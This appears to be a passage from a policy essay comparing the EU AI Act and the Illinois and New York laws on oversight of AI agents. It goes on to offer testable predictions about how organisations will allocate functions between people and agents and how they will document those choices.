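| EU AI Act, human oversight duties | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems | For most listed uses, the provider itself, subject to inspection by national authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

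Illinois has gone furthest towards outside review. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent to the state's audit requirement. But the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the section on its "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Most decisions about what an agent may do, such as whether it may send a customer a refund, do not involve such risks. The audit requirement also does not apply to companies that only use agents.

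The audit could still cover some allocations within the laboratories. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address internal governance and the risks of using models internally. If a developer promises in its framework that a person will approve every change to an agent's monitoring system, the auditor can check whether that happens. A vaguer promise would give the auditor less to check, so a developer has some reason to avoid details.

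The auditor also has less power than the NRC. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor, who reports on the developer's compliance and makes recommendations. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The NRC can refuse to license a reactor, which costs the applicant far more than these penalties.

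New York's final law also relies on a published framework. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new state office can make rules under the law. Those rules could later include a more detailed duty, but the office would first have to decide that the division of work between people and machines matters to catastrophic risk.

The EU's duties are closer to function allocation. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, a requirement that resembles the cognitive support Pulliam and colleagues wanted. The provider must document an assessment of the oversight measures needed. But it can meet these duties for the system as a whole without listing each function, comparing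 possible performers or explaining why it gave each function to a person or the machine.

These duties will also start later than first planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the date for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An agent that screens job applicants would then come under the rules, but one that only writes software for an online shop probably would not.

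### Detailed schemes will be cited more than applied

Unless a customer or regulator insists on a detailed scheme, organisations will probably complete one for only a few of their agents, however often researchers cite it. Earlier methods took up their users' time and brought them little benefit, and the same is true of a scheme with eleven characteristics to consider for every piece of work.

AI drafting takes little effort, which is the best reason to expect a different outcome. Dayos's scoring of IT requests is also a case of formal allocation, but the company asked only three questions about each type of request, so the case supports the prediction as much as it weakens it.

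Published case studies can't settle this prediction, because companies may use a scheme without telling anyone. Researchers would have to ask a random sample of organisations with working agents for dated documents. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, at least a quarter of the sample had completed a detailed published scheme before setting permissions and could point to a permission that changed as a result. The quarter is arbitrary, but researchers need to choose a threshold before they see the answers.

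### Short lists and level scales will last longer

The Fitts list stayed in use longer than the more careful methods that followed it, partly because designers could remember it. Feng and colleagues' five levels are also easy to remember, and other frameworks have already borrowed them. They may stay useful longer than the Fitts list, because a description like "the user approves risky steps" doesn't depend on what machines can currently do. They will probably be used mainly as a shared vocabulary, since one level per agent is often too crude for setting actual permissions.

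A scheme's length matters much less if software applies it. Engineers don't want to rate eleven characteristics for each of a thousand actions, but a program could do so in the background, much as Claude Code's automated check already examines each action. Detailed schemes might then stay in use inside products, even if users never read about them. If organisations' permission policies in 2030 refer to such multi-factor schemes more often than to levels or short lists, simplicity will have mattered less than the history suggests.

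### Product defaults will settle most allocations

Designers of earlier systems often chose the equipment first and then found that their choice had already determined the allocation. Agent vendors make a similar choice for their customers when they set default permissions. Most users will probably keep a default that is tolerable and takes thought to change.

Changing a setting is much easier than replacing a pump controller, and most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed or relaxed the old default approval checks. But those checks annoyed people by interrupting them. Users may keep a default longer if it interrupts them less, and they can't change it if an administrator locks it for the whole company.

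Users might also keep a default because they agree with it. A vendor could distinguish agreement from inertia by randomly giving half its new users one default and half another. If both groups had much the same settings after three months, defaults would not be deciding the allocation. Even if defaults had a strong effect, they would affect only what an agent may do within a job, and people would still choose which jobs to give it, as OpenAI's researchers do.

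### Full records will appear where a reviewer requires them

A full record would list each function, who or what performs it, and why, as applications for a reactor licence do. If AI laws don't change, records this complete will probably remain rare among organisations that use agents, except in industries that already have a demanding regulator.

Large customers could take the regulator's place. A bank can refuse to buy an agent until the vendor explains who approves payments, and it has other vendors to choose from. Defence customers had a similar power and often didn't use it, but they needed the equipment more than a bank needs a particular agent. Software also makes part of the record automatically. A log can list every permission and the date it changed, though it won't normally contain the reasons or the rejected alternatives.

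The prediction would be wrong if, in a random sample of organisations that no regulator or customer requires to keep full records, most kept them anyway. It would also be wrong if a rule required full records and organisations responded with only general statements about human oversight.

### Some records will be written after the decision

If a reviewer asks for reasons but not for a dated record of alternatives, some organisations will set the permissions first and explain them later. Mitsubishi's plan for allocating functions came years into a reactor's licensing, after its engineers had chosen the main safety systems. AI models make late explanations easier because they can write a persuasive justification for whatever permissions are already in place.

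Software also makes it easier to detect allocation records written after the decision was made. An auditor can compare the date of the record with the date an agent first received the permission, whereas inspecting a finished valve doesn't reveal when an engineer decided to automate it. Organisations that expect this check may do the analysis earlier, or may only create the file earlier.

A stricter prediction is that at least a quarter of the records reviewers examine will have been written after the permissions they justify were granted. Predicting only that "some" will be late is too weak, because one late record would confirm it. The stricter prediction would fail if auditors who can see both sets of dates found a smaller share. A late record can still be useful if writing it leads someone to withdraw a permission, so the auditors should also count how many permissions changed after the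 records were written.
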